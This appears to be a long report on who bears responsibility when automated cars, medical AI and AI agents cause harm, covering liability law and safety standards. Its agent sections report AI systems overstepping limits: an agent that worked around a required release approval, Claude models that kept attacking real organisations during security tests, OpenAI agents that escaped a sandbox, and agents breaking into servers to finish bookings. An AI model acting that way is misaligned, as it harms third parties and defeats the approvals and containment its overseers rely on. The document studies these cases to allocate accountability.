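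A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, he needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can challenge any of these presumptions. If an alert came late, the manufacturer might use the car's logs to show that the fog appeared too suddenly for any system to give an earlier warning.

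The directive also differs from the Chinese rule when a defect and someone else's mistake both contribute to the harm. The driver's fault doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to an injured pedestrian. In the earlier example, the pedestrian could claim the whole 1 million from the manufacturer, which would then have to pursue the driver for his share. If the driver is injured, a court can reduce his compensation because he was at fault, possibly to nothing.

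### One fog bank under both designs

Suppose a delivery company's van is driving on a motorway with its automation engaged and an employee in the driver's seat. Fog forms, but the van doesn't detect it. The van gives an alert one second before it hits a stationary car, injuring the person inside. The table shows who would be responsible for each part of the event. It assumes that the British Act is fully in force and that China passes its draft unchanged. It also applies the AI Act as if vehicles weren't exempt, to show how that Act divides the duties.

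| Part of the event | UK and China: van legally drives itself | UK and China: employee must supervise | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear limits on fog | Self-driving entity (UK); manufacturer or importer (China) | Manufacturer, if its claims were misleading or the van was defective | Developer, under Article 13 |
| Van fails to detect the fog | The same company | Employee, who should have been watching; manufacturer too if there was a defect | Developer, for the design; delivery company, if it ignored the instructions |
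| Alert comes one second before impact | Self-driving entity (UK); no specific handover rule in the draft chapter (China) | Employee already had the duty to drive; the late alert may be a defect | Developer, because no one could use the alert |
| Employee had no training | Delivery company, as employer; in China, the manufacturer must also train the van's owner | Delivery company, as employer | Delivery company, under Article 26 |
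| Van was too fast for the fog | Self-driving entity faces the regulator (UK); manufacturer or importer answers for the violation (China) | Employee | Left to national traffic law |
| Injured person's losses | Van's insurer, which may recover from others (UK); insurance, then ordinary fault and defect rules (China) | Employee's side, if negligent; manufacturer, if there was a defect | Manufacturer in full for a defect; employee's side under national law |

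The two middle columns describe the same fog and the same one-second alert. Only the van's legal status differs, yet most of the duties move from a company to an employee who earns a driver's wage. Rules based on legal status are easy to apply, since investigators can usually establish from the logs whether the feature was engaged. But they are fair only if people can do what the status requires of them. At Level 2, the law expects the employee to see through the same fog and notice what the van's sensors miss.

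The EU column has no such jump, but several parties share responsibility for each failure. The developer may argue that the delivery company ignored its instructions, and the delivery company may argue that nobody could have followed them. Their dispute could take years, but under the Product Liability Directive the injured person can claim against the manufacturer without waiting for it to end.

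### Whether oversight duties move the blame to deployers

Green's criticism of human oversight policies, described earlier, applies to the AI Act too. Article 14 lets a developer leave some safeguards to the deployer. A developer could write in its instructions that a qualified person must verify every result, knowing that staff on a busy ward will never do so. When a wrong result harms a patient, the hospital appears to have broken Article 26, and the developer can point to its instructions. Both face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

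One argument for giving deployers duties is that only they know the setting. Michigan and Emory, for example, needed very different alert thresholds for the same sepsis model. Epic, the model's developer, couldn't have worked out those thresholds on its own, nor could it know how many nurses each hospital has at night or which fields its staff leave blank. If deployers had no duties, nobody with that knowledge would have to use it. A developer responsible for everything might also refuse to sell to small hospitals, or restrict its product until it was of little use.

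This reply is convincing for duties that depend on local knowledge, such as choosing thresholds, training staff and deciding which patients are suitable. But it doesn't justify making a deployer answer for errors that its staff cannot detect. The maker of the retinal test accepted that distinction when it took on liability for the test's readings. The AI Act also partly supports the distinction, because a provider whose instructions are impossible to follow has not designed a system that people can oversee effectively.

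A deployer would need evidence to make that argument. The provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documents, but the Act doesn't specify an experiment in which typical staff try to catch the system's errors. Green's proposal to require empirical evidence before adoption would supply one. Without such an experiment, the hospital would have to show after an accident that its nurses couldn't have done what it had agreed they would do.

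The objection is weaker for compensation. A deployer that only uses a product isn't normally liable under the Product Liability Directive, and the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a patient by blaming the hospital's staff. Contracts can't remove the patient's rights under the directive. To claim from the hospital, the patient usually has to prove fault under national law, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made such claims easier to prove. An injured patient may therefore find the developer easier to sue than the hospital, even if a regulator fines only the hospital.

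## Dividing responsibility for AI agents

Road and medical rules depend on somebody being able to say what a system is for, but an AI agent may do a different job every hour. Its user might ask it to book a table, then sort a folder, then find out why a payment failed. It does these jobs in software that belongs to a restaurant, a cloud company and a bank, any of which can redesign its website without warning the people who built the agent.

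### Many actions and many hands

In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives on who should be responsible for an agent's mistakes. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) links the size of the possible harm to the agent's tools, which are the programs it uses to search, write files or pay for things. An agent with a payment tool can do damage itself, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does none until a person acts on it.

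Control over an agent is also split among more parties than control over a car. The model developer trains the language model that plans the work and is the only party that can retrain it. A tool maker supplies software that carries out the plan, such as a program that clicks and types in a web browser. Another company may combine the two into a product. A deployer then connects the product to its own accounts, and a user tells the agent what to do.

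The supervisor often sees only part of the work. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of the Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits one task among thousands of subagents, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, told a US Senate subcommittee that agents often do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

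### Permissions in place of conditions

A deployer who can't list the situations an agent will meet can still specify what the agent is allowed to do. For example, if the deployer forbids payments above £100, the bank can refuse them without anyone knowing what situation the agent is in. By contrast, if the developer of a motorway driving feature rules out its use in fog, somebody has to detect the fog to enforce the limit.

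ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* recommends setting these limits for each task and gives the example of an agent that handles invoices. The agent could settle small discrepancies within a tolerance the finance team agreed, and send unusual cases to a person along with the records. Changes to a supplier's bank details would go through a separate check outside the agent's control. A single switch marked "autonomous" or "human approved" couldn't set a different limit for each of these cases.

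The table extends this example, with invented figures.

| Limit | For the invoice agent | Who can set it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads invoices but not payroll | Deployer, with controls that the product offers | A login opens more than the deployer realises |
| Spending | £100 per invoice and £1,000 a day | Deployer, or its bank | Repeated small losses under the limit |
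| Irreversible actions | Can't change bank details | Deployer; tool maker, by leaving the function out | A step that seemed reversible isn't |
| Stopping to ask | Refers any invoice without a matching order | Deployer or user | The model doesn't ask, or nobody answers |
| Logs | Records each input, action and approval | Product's builder records; deployer keeps and reads | Nobody reads them |
| Named owner | Head of accounts | Deployer | The owner can't switch the agent off |

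The daily spending cap matters as much as the cap per invoice. Without it, an agent that repeated a £100 mistake 500 times would lose £50,000 without breaking any rule.

Some of these limits hold whatever the model does, and others work only if the model follows them. If the bank enforces the cap, ordinary software compares the payment with the cap and refuses it if it is too large. If the cap is a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model has to notice that the sentence applies and obey it. One error by the model can then cause both the excessive payment and the failure to stop it, just as one camera error can defeat both a car's driving software and its visibility check if they use the same cameras.

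Even an enforced limit covers only the routes its author thought of. One member of the Singapore group described an agent that had fixed a bug and was ready to release the fix. Only the head of engineering could approve a release, and he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the code anyway. A deployer who grants broad tools will struggle to find all such routes. Permission to "use the web browser" sets almost no limit, because a browser can reach a bank or a government office as easily as a restaurant.

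A rule about asking a person should also cover what the agent does if the person doesn't reply. For most office work, the agent can wait, which is a far easier fallback than stopping a car on a motorway. Waiting may mean losing a sale or a place in a class, and the deployer should accept that risk beforehand. Otherwise the model has to decide whether to follow the rule or avoid the delay.

Deployers can also make actions easier to undo. The IMDA paper gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods throughout the week while staff review the purchases once a week. If the suppliers' contracts let the company cancel within a week, staff can still reverse a mistaken purchase when they review it. Without that clause, they would find the mistake too late. Weekly review with a right to cancel seems a better use of people's time than asking them to approve every purchase, because approval quickly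 becomes a habit.

Logs have a gap where one company's system passes work to another's. In a hypothetical example from an opinion piece in Observer, a patient receives the wrong medicine after one agent assists with the diagnosis, another writes the prescription and a third dispenses it. Each company records only its own agent's actions, so none has a record of what passed between the agents. The companies also have little reason to create such a record, because it would show which of them was to blame. The piece predicts that large customers will demand these records in their contracts before any legislature requires them.

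Naming an owner is meant to keep blame from falling on whichever employee acted last. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, told ITPro that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". The owner needs the authority to narrow the agent's permissions or suspend it, because otherwise they would take the blame for an agent they could not control.

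Private users can set very few of these limits. They depend on the controls the product's builder provides, and may not know what the agent can reach. A separate IMDA governance framework, summarised by Latham & Watkins, recommends that organisations tell users what actions an agent can take, what data it can access, and where to report a problem. Model developers can also cut off a customer who misuses a model on their servers, but they give up this control when they release a model for anyone to download.

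### When security tests reached real companies

A model and its supervisors can both be wrong about which limits are in force. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations while being tested on hacking. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, supplied by a contractor called Irregular, did have internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

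Anthropic used the reasoning the models wrote while working to judge what they had recognised. Claude Opus 4.7 reached one organisation in four runs. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real system, and it continued the attack. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. It never revisited that conclusion, and harmful software it had published ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model also treated real systems as simulated for most of its run, but it stopped after working out that one of them was unrelated to the exercise.

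These responses show that detecting a departure from operating conditions and falling back are separate jobs. Mythos 5 had evidence that it had left its operating conditions but didn't detect the change, because it interpreted the evidence to fit the prompt. Opus 4.7 detected the change but had no effective fallback. The research model detected the change and fell back, but only after it had compromised a real system, and Anthropic wanted it to stop sooner.

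The difference between the models is weak evidence that newer ones behave better. Anthropic points out that these were three isolated incidents in different scenarios, not a controlled comparison, and the research model's good result comes from one run. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acted, as the Singapore group discusses at length.

The human supervisors held the same false belief as the models. The earliest incidents were in April, but Anthropic began its search only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own agents. It examined 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. Reviewers reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. The records were enough to identify the incidents once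 someone knew what to search for, but an automatic alarm on any outside connection could have warned the supervisors in April.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and doesn't specify which company was supposed to close it. It writes that both companies could have checked the connections before testing and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It is nonetheless approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and plans to check its contractors more rigorously. Anthropic thereby accepts role responsibility for preventing a repeat, but doesn't admit liability to the three organisations. Irregular is conducting its own investigation.

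Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an interest in describing the incidents this way. The description fits the start of each incident well, since the models had false information and an instruction to attack. It fits Opus 4.7's later conduct less well, because by then the model had identified its target as real. Anthropic itself judges that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what it wants, whatever the model had concluded about its environment.

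In this case, somebody could have written down the operating conditions. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had listed which systems were in scope. Instead, the prompt described the environment without specifying the permitted targets, so when the description turned out to be false, nothing in the prompt limited which systems the models could target.

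OpenAI's agents instead exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated environment, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Because Anthropic's tests lacked a barrier that everyone thought was there, and OpenAI's agents broke through theirs, a deployer has to test both whether a limit exists and whether it can contain the agent.

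### Removing the excuse that the AI did it

Courts and legislators have made the most progress on the simplest question, whether a company can avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay.

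Air Canada argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay. The choice of defendant was easy because the airline ran the website and the claimant, Moffatt, was its customer.

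California applies a similar principle to a much wider group. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to an article on Mondaq. Losing this defence doesn't make a defendant liable, because the injured person still needs a valid claim against that defendant, for example that a deployer was negligent.

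The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would create new liability only for hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.

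The bill addresses a problem with existing law. Hacking offences generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, but a company may not have known what its agent was doing. The Singapore group encountered the same problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. The court judged what a party knew by what its programmer knew when writing the program. That test is workable for a program that follows fixed rules, but it could excuse a company whenever its agent did something the programmers had never considered.

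Hawley and Murphy's test for developers is whether they knew or "had reason to know" of the agent's abilities, not of the particular attack. A developer that has tested its model for hacking skill, as Anthropic does, could hardly deny knowing. This might discourage testing, but staying ignorant has limited benefit because a developer may still have had reason to know.

The treatment of operators is less clear. MeriTalk's summary uses "recklessly" to describe the agent's behavior, but Hawley, in an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". A careful user whose agent acted recklessly might be liable under the first reading but not the second. The bill remains a proposal, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation.

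### Contracts, strict liability and layers of choice

Senators have proposed making developers liable, but some developers are using contracts to shift liability to their customers. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The article doesn't name the provider.

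Such a clause binds only the companies that agreed to it. A stranger whose data leaks can still sue the provider, and a regulator can still investigate it. Customers with enough bargaining power can ask for the opposite, a promise that the provider will reimburse them. Observer warns that the reimbursement is almost always capped and that the promise doesn't stop anyone from suing the customer.

The Singapore group considered two broader approaches, negligence and strict liability, without recommending either. Under negligence law, an injured person must show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. Most members thought existing law could handle many cases, but claimants would find the facts hard and expensive to prove. Strict liability would remove the need to prove a lack of care, and one version would require a single company to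 compensate the victim first and then recover money from the others.

Supporters of strict liability emphasise that victims wouldn't have to trace a fault through training data, tools and prompts. Opponents fear open-ended claims, and argue that careful developers would be treated like careless ones. The second objection is overstated, because a developer that halved its accidents would roughly halve what it paid, and so would still have a reason to test. A more serious concern, as with drivers, is that users who never pay for mistakes may supervise less carefully.

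Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five layers of human choice. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, published by The Brighter Side of News, lists them as the objective a developer sets, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and the care taken after release. At each layer, an investigator would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility.

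Hilbert doesn't claim that this produces exact percentages. It is mainly useful because it includes decisions that an inquiry into the last few minutes before an incident would miss, such as rewarding a model for finishing tasks without penalising it for using bad methods. The fifth layer is also useful because it covers a company that learns of a dangerous habit in its agent and leaves the agent running. Hilbert also suggests presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show that it took adequate care.

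### One midnight booking

The Singapore group tested its ideas on an invented user, Alice. Company Y sells her a personal assistant that operates a web browser. Y's terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and make users responsible for whatever it does. Alice stores her contact and card details, along with a payment limit, in a document on cloud company Z's servers. She tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action.

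She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the break-in as a high-impact action but goes ahead because Alice is asleep and the class might fill up.

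Something like this example may already have happened. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

Alice's payment limit didn't help because the harm didn't involve a payment. Her instruction to ask first addressed the right danger, but it relied on the model to obey. Y could have tested how reliably the agent obeyed such instructions and added its own barriers. The model developer could have trained the model more firmly against illegal actions and disclosed how often it failed to ask. The tool maker's browser software correctly carried out the clicks it received, but it could have blocked sites known to be harmful.

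The table applies each rule to Z's claim for its losses, as if all of them were law in the same place.

| Rule | Who would answer to Z | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Whoever the agent was acting for | Whether that was Y or Alice |
| AB 316 | Nobody automatically, but nobody can blame the agent | Who was at fault |
| Proposed Act | Model developer or Y, if it knew the agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards | Whether the "operator" is Y or Alice |
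| Y's terms | Nobody, because Z never agreed to them | Whether Y can recover its costs from Alice |
| Negligence | Anyone who took too little care, and possibly nobody | Whether Y owed a duty to a stranger like Z |
| Strict liability | A company chosen in advance by law | Which company, and up to what amount |
| Hilbert's layers | Everyone whose choices foreseeably contributed | How large each share is |

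The rules differ most on how responsible Alice is. Y's terms make her responsible for everything, while negligence law would compare her with a reasonable non-technical user, who would probably have done less than she did. She was asleep, and watching the agent all night would have defeated the purpose of having it. Her only control over the break-in was an instruction that the agent didn't follow.

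Agency law, the rules about acting on another's behalf, could still make Alice responsible. The Mondaq article suggests that a user who has repeatedly let an agent perform a type of task may have given it implied authority to continue. But repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warned, so a court should be slow to treat them as consent. Alice never approved anything like a break-in, so the implied authority argument should not apply to her, but it might apply to a user who had routinely clicked "yes" to unusual logins.

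Negligence and strict liability differ most if nobody could have foreseen the break-in. The law generally requires a defendant to foresee the type of harm, not how it came about. In the Singapore group's example, a trading agent steals from other people's accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft but should have foreseen financial loss, which an ordinary bad trade could also cause. Z could describe its loss as financial too. Y would reply that a break-in is a wholly abnormal result of asking for a place in a class.

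Some members of the group thought that Y's reply should fail, because everyone who builds or uses agents knows they can behave unpredictably. The July disclosures strengthen that view for model developers, who can now hardly claim that they never imagined an agent breaking into an outside company to finish a task. Alice could still claim this, because she had read only a general warning about unexpected actions. The same break-in may therefore be foreseeable to the developer but not to the user.

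Contracts can also undo a court's division of blame. Suppose Z loses $100,000, and a court finds the model developer 60% responsible and Y 40%. If the law requires Y to pay first, Y pays Z the full $100,000 and should then recover $60,000 from the developer. But if Y accepted terms that made it solely responsible for the model's mistakes, and the court enforces them, Y recovers nothing. Z is compensated either way, but the developer, the only party able to retrain the model, pays nothing for the failure. A legislature that wanted strict liability to improve the models would also have to restrict these clauses.

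## Checking the division against technical standards

A contract or a statute can give someone the duty to catch a system's failures, but it can't show that the person is able to catch them. An assessor checks this by comparing the product with a written standard. Assessors may work for a regulator, a test laboratory or a certification company.

A performance standard sets a result that the product must reach, such as an alert within ten seconds of the driver looking away. A process standard sets out work that the developer must do and record, such as listing the hazards and deciding who deals with each one. Process records can show an assessor that the developer thought about fog, but the assessor needs a performance test to find out how the car behaves in it. Because a test covers only some conditions, the assessor also needs the records to check whether anyone considered the others.

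### How much credit a developer can take for the driver

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles – Functional safety* (2018), is the car industry's main standard for faults in electronics and software, such as a failed sensor or a crashed program. For each hazard a fault could cause, the developer rates how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm (called controllability). The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest.

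Suppose a fault could make the steering pull towards the next lane on a motorway. The harm could be fatal and cars are often on motorways, so the first two ratings are the highest possible. The level then depends only on how easily the driver could prevent the harm.

| Controllability class | Share of drivers or others who can usually avoid the harm | Level for the steering fault |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Practically everyone | None; ordinary quality control |
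| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% | D |

The usual target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours at level D and fewer than one per 10 million hours at level C. A developer who can argue that 90% of drivers would cope may therefore accept ten times the failure rate.

The evidence for that argument can be weak. For class C2, an annex to ISO 26262 accepts a test in which 20 drivers all cope. With 95% confidence, this shows that at least about 86% of drivers would cope, which is below the class's limit. To show 90%, 29 drivers would all have to cope, and to show 99%, 299 would. According to the annex, a test for C1 might not be feasible.

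The classes also assume a driver who is fit to drive, properly trained and obeying the law. That is reasonable for a fault in a car driven by hand. After an hour of watching a feature that works, the same driver may respond much more slowly, so a developer shouldn't reuse a controllability rating from a manual car without retesting it.

### Hazards without a fault

A car's cameras can fail to detect a lorry in fog even when every part of the car is working as its engineers intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles – Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like this, where the design isn't good enough for the situation. It also covers hazards that arise when a person misuses the feature in a way the developer could have foreseen.

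The developer first looks for "triggering conditions", such as fog or low sun, that could turn a limitation of the design into dangerous behaviour. It then changes the design, for example by adding radar, or narrows the operating conditions listed under ISO 34503. ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tests known hazards to check whether the changes worked, and uses long drives and randomly varied simulations to look for unknown ones, including undetected departures from the operating conditions.

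The search can't show that no unknown hazards remain, so the developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much testing it needs to be confident of staying within that limit. If it accepts one hazardous event per 10 million kilometres, it needs to drive about 30 million kilometres without one to be 95% confident of meeting its target. Those kilometres must include a realistic share of fog. ISO 21448 doesn't set the acceptable rate, so two developers could follow it correctly and choose very different rates.

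ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, so its analysis includes the supervisor's behavior. A developer who knows that drivers look at their phones has to treat this as part of how people will use the feature, rather than dismiss it as the driver's breach of duty. In this respect the standard suits supervised driving better than the controllability classes do.

### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for one kind of Level 3 feature, the automated lane keeping system, which drives on motorway-type roads without supervision. The regulation's introduction, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle". The regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h when it took effect in January 2021, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

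The system must recognise when it needs to hand control back, and must then issue a "transition demand". If the reason is predictable, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop by itself before that point. If the reason is unexpected, such as fog, the demand comes when the system detects it. The demand must escalate within four seconds.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally a gentle stop with its hazard lights on. The system must keep driving until the manoeuvre begins, which can't be less than ten seconds after the demand unless the car or the system has a severe fault. The regulation also requires the system to avoid an imminent collision without relying on the driver, for example when a lorry appears two seconds ahead.

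At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in the ten seconds before the manoeuvre begins and another 35 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the intended maximum under the regulation. At 130 km/h, the two distances are 361 and 163 metres, more than half a kilometre in total. If the system detects the fog only once its cameras are blinded, the car has to cover that distance in conditions the system can't handle, though the system can reduce the danger by slowing down during the transition.

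The car also checks that someone is there to respond. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. This would detect a driver who had fallen asleep or left the seat. A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves, so she would pass the check. This is by design, because at Level 3 she is allowed to stop watching the road.

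### Does a fixed period make Level 3 safe?

Koopman argues in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that ten seconds will clearly be too short for a driver to take over in complex situations at higher speeds. A driver who has been told that the car drives itself may be absorbed in a video game, and she has to work out what is happening around her before she can act safely. Koopman adds that even in a slow traffic jam, it is unacceptable for a car to hit the one in front at up to 60 km/h because its driver missed a ten-second deadline.

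Koopman more broadly criticises the minimum requirements in SAE's definition of Level 3, under which the automation need not warn the driver of an "evident" vehicle failure. He doubts that ordinary drivers notice such failures, since some already drive with a flat tyre or smoke pouring from the engine.

Koopman suggests several solutions. The car could monitor the driver well enough to ensure that she is ready, though this is even harder when she has no part in the driving. Or the developer could restrict the feature to places where stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, and make the car stop for every relevant failure it detects, whether or not the driver responds. He thought Regulation 157 was moving towards the second solution. But he wrote when the limit was still 60 km/h, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is in much more danger when the traffic behind it is travelling at 130 km/h.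 A car that could always reach a safe stop without help would solve the problem, but it would be a Level 4 system.

There is still a good case for a fixed period. An assessor can measure ten seconds with a stopwatch, but people would argue after every crash about whether the driver had "enough time". A developer can't shorten a fixed period to suit short-range sensors. Drivers can learn what to expect, and the law has to set some point at which the duty to drive passes to the user-in-charge. One of the reviews of take-over experiments also considered ten seconds adequate for a distracted driver.

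Ten seconds can still serve as the minimum time the car must give the driver, but Koopman's objection shows that it isn't evidence she will have understood the situation by then. A developer who relies on her to prevent a crash after the ten seconds needs other evidence of that. The period matters much less if the car stops safely when she does nothing.

### Supervised driving and the IIHS tests

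Level 2 has no grace period, because the driver is supposed to be watching already. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the vehicle forum, covers these Level 2 "driver control assistance systems" and has been in force since 22 September 2024. The system assists the driver but doesn't take over her responsibility, so the requirements largely aim to keep her engaged. The car must monitor her for signs of disengagement, escalate its warnings, and stop if she still doesn't respond. The regulation also has chapters on validating the system before approval and monitoring it in use.

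The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has tested such safeguards in cars on sale. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), it rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal, 11 poor and none good.

The engineers played the part of an inattentive driver. According to IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), they covered the driver-monitoring camera with foil, draped cheesecloth over the driver's face, and hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate hands. For a phone, the driver held a block of black foam. To meet the requirements for attention reminders and emergency procedures, the car had to do the following after the driver disengaged:

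| Time | Required response |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | Two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light |
| Before 20 seconds | A third kind of alert, or the start of an emergency slowdown |
| Within 35 seconds | Start of a slowdown, whatever alerts have been given |

The car should also call for help and stop the driver from using the automation again on that trip. Only General Motors' system met all the emergency requirements. Lexus's Teammate, the only system rated acceptable, began its alerts after four seconds and started to slow the car after 16. Seven systems didn't give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. The state of the technology doesn't excuse these failures, because IIHS found that at least one system did well in every category. IIHS also thought some of the fixes might need only a software update. Manufacturers have had time to make such updates since, and the two Tesla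 systems had software from before a recall in December 2023, so these results don't describe current cars.

These are proper performance tests, but they measure how the car responds to an inattentive driver, not how the driver responds to a failing car. At 120 km/h, a car that waited the full 35 seconds before slowing would travel more than a kilometre with nobody watching. The lorry in the earlier fog example was 4.5 seconds away when it became visible. A driver who looked down at that moment would get Teammate's first alert half a second before reaching it.

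The test conditions are also easy for the cameras. IIHS tests on flat, straight roads with clear markings, in daylight, and never in rain, fog or smoke. If the car is driving towards the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. This makes comparisons between cars fair, which is the purpose of the ratings, but buyers can't infer anything from them about supervision in fog or low sun. IIHS runs most of the tests three times, which is reasonable for software that behaves consistently but would be far too few runs for measuring people.

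### The new UN rules for automated driving

Regulation 157 covers one feature on one kind of road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for automated driving in general, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. The new rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task. They exclude assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, so they don't apply to Level 2 features.

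The forum approved two documents with closely matching technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all or part of it, or give written notice that it can't. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

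Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains how the rules divide responsibility for the fallback. Some features need a "fallback user" to take over on request, while others must manage without one. A feature that relies on a fallback user must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. Amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that the draft text includes a criterion based on whether a person is looking at the area relevant to driving. Checking readiness is better than relying on a countdown alone, but a user who is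 looking at the road may still fail to act.

SAE International wanted the accompanying guidance to be clearer about where the car should stop. It proposed requiring both kinds of feature to aim for a safe location after leaving their operating conditions, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). That would partly answer Koopman's objection, because having a person in the car would no longer justify a worse stop.

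Most of the new rules concern process. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative explained at a session in March that the rules rely more on the developer's safety management, its safety case (a written argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. Assessors will still see results from simulations, test tracks and public roads, but the rules don't set a number that those results have to reach.

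Overall, the draft requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". In comments to NHTSA, a consumer group and the carmakers' lobby both questioned how anyone would measure this. Consumer Reports (2026) wrote that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) complained that the draft doesn't define the baseline, explain how to demonstrate equivalence, or give a benchmark for "sufficient" validation.

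Consumer Reports wants independent assessment of every safety case, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance replies that process rules set no minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers bring their own subjective judgment. The Alliance is right that reviewers can't apply a minimum that doesn't exist. But they can still find gaps in testing that a developer with a launch date to meet has a reason not to look for, such as a feature that was never tested in fog.

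The Alliance also asks NHTSA to replace the rule that a system "shall not cause collisions" with a test of unreasonable risk. No driver, human or automated, could guarantee never causing a collision. The new test would be achievable, but compliance still couldn't be measured because "unreasonable" has no numerical threshold.

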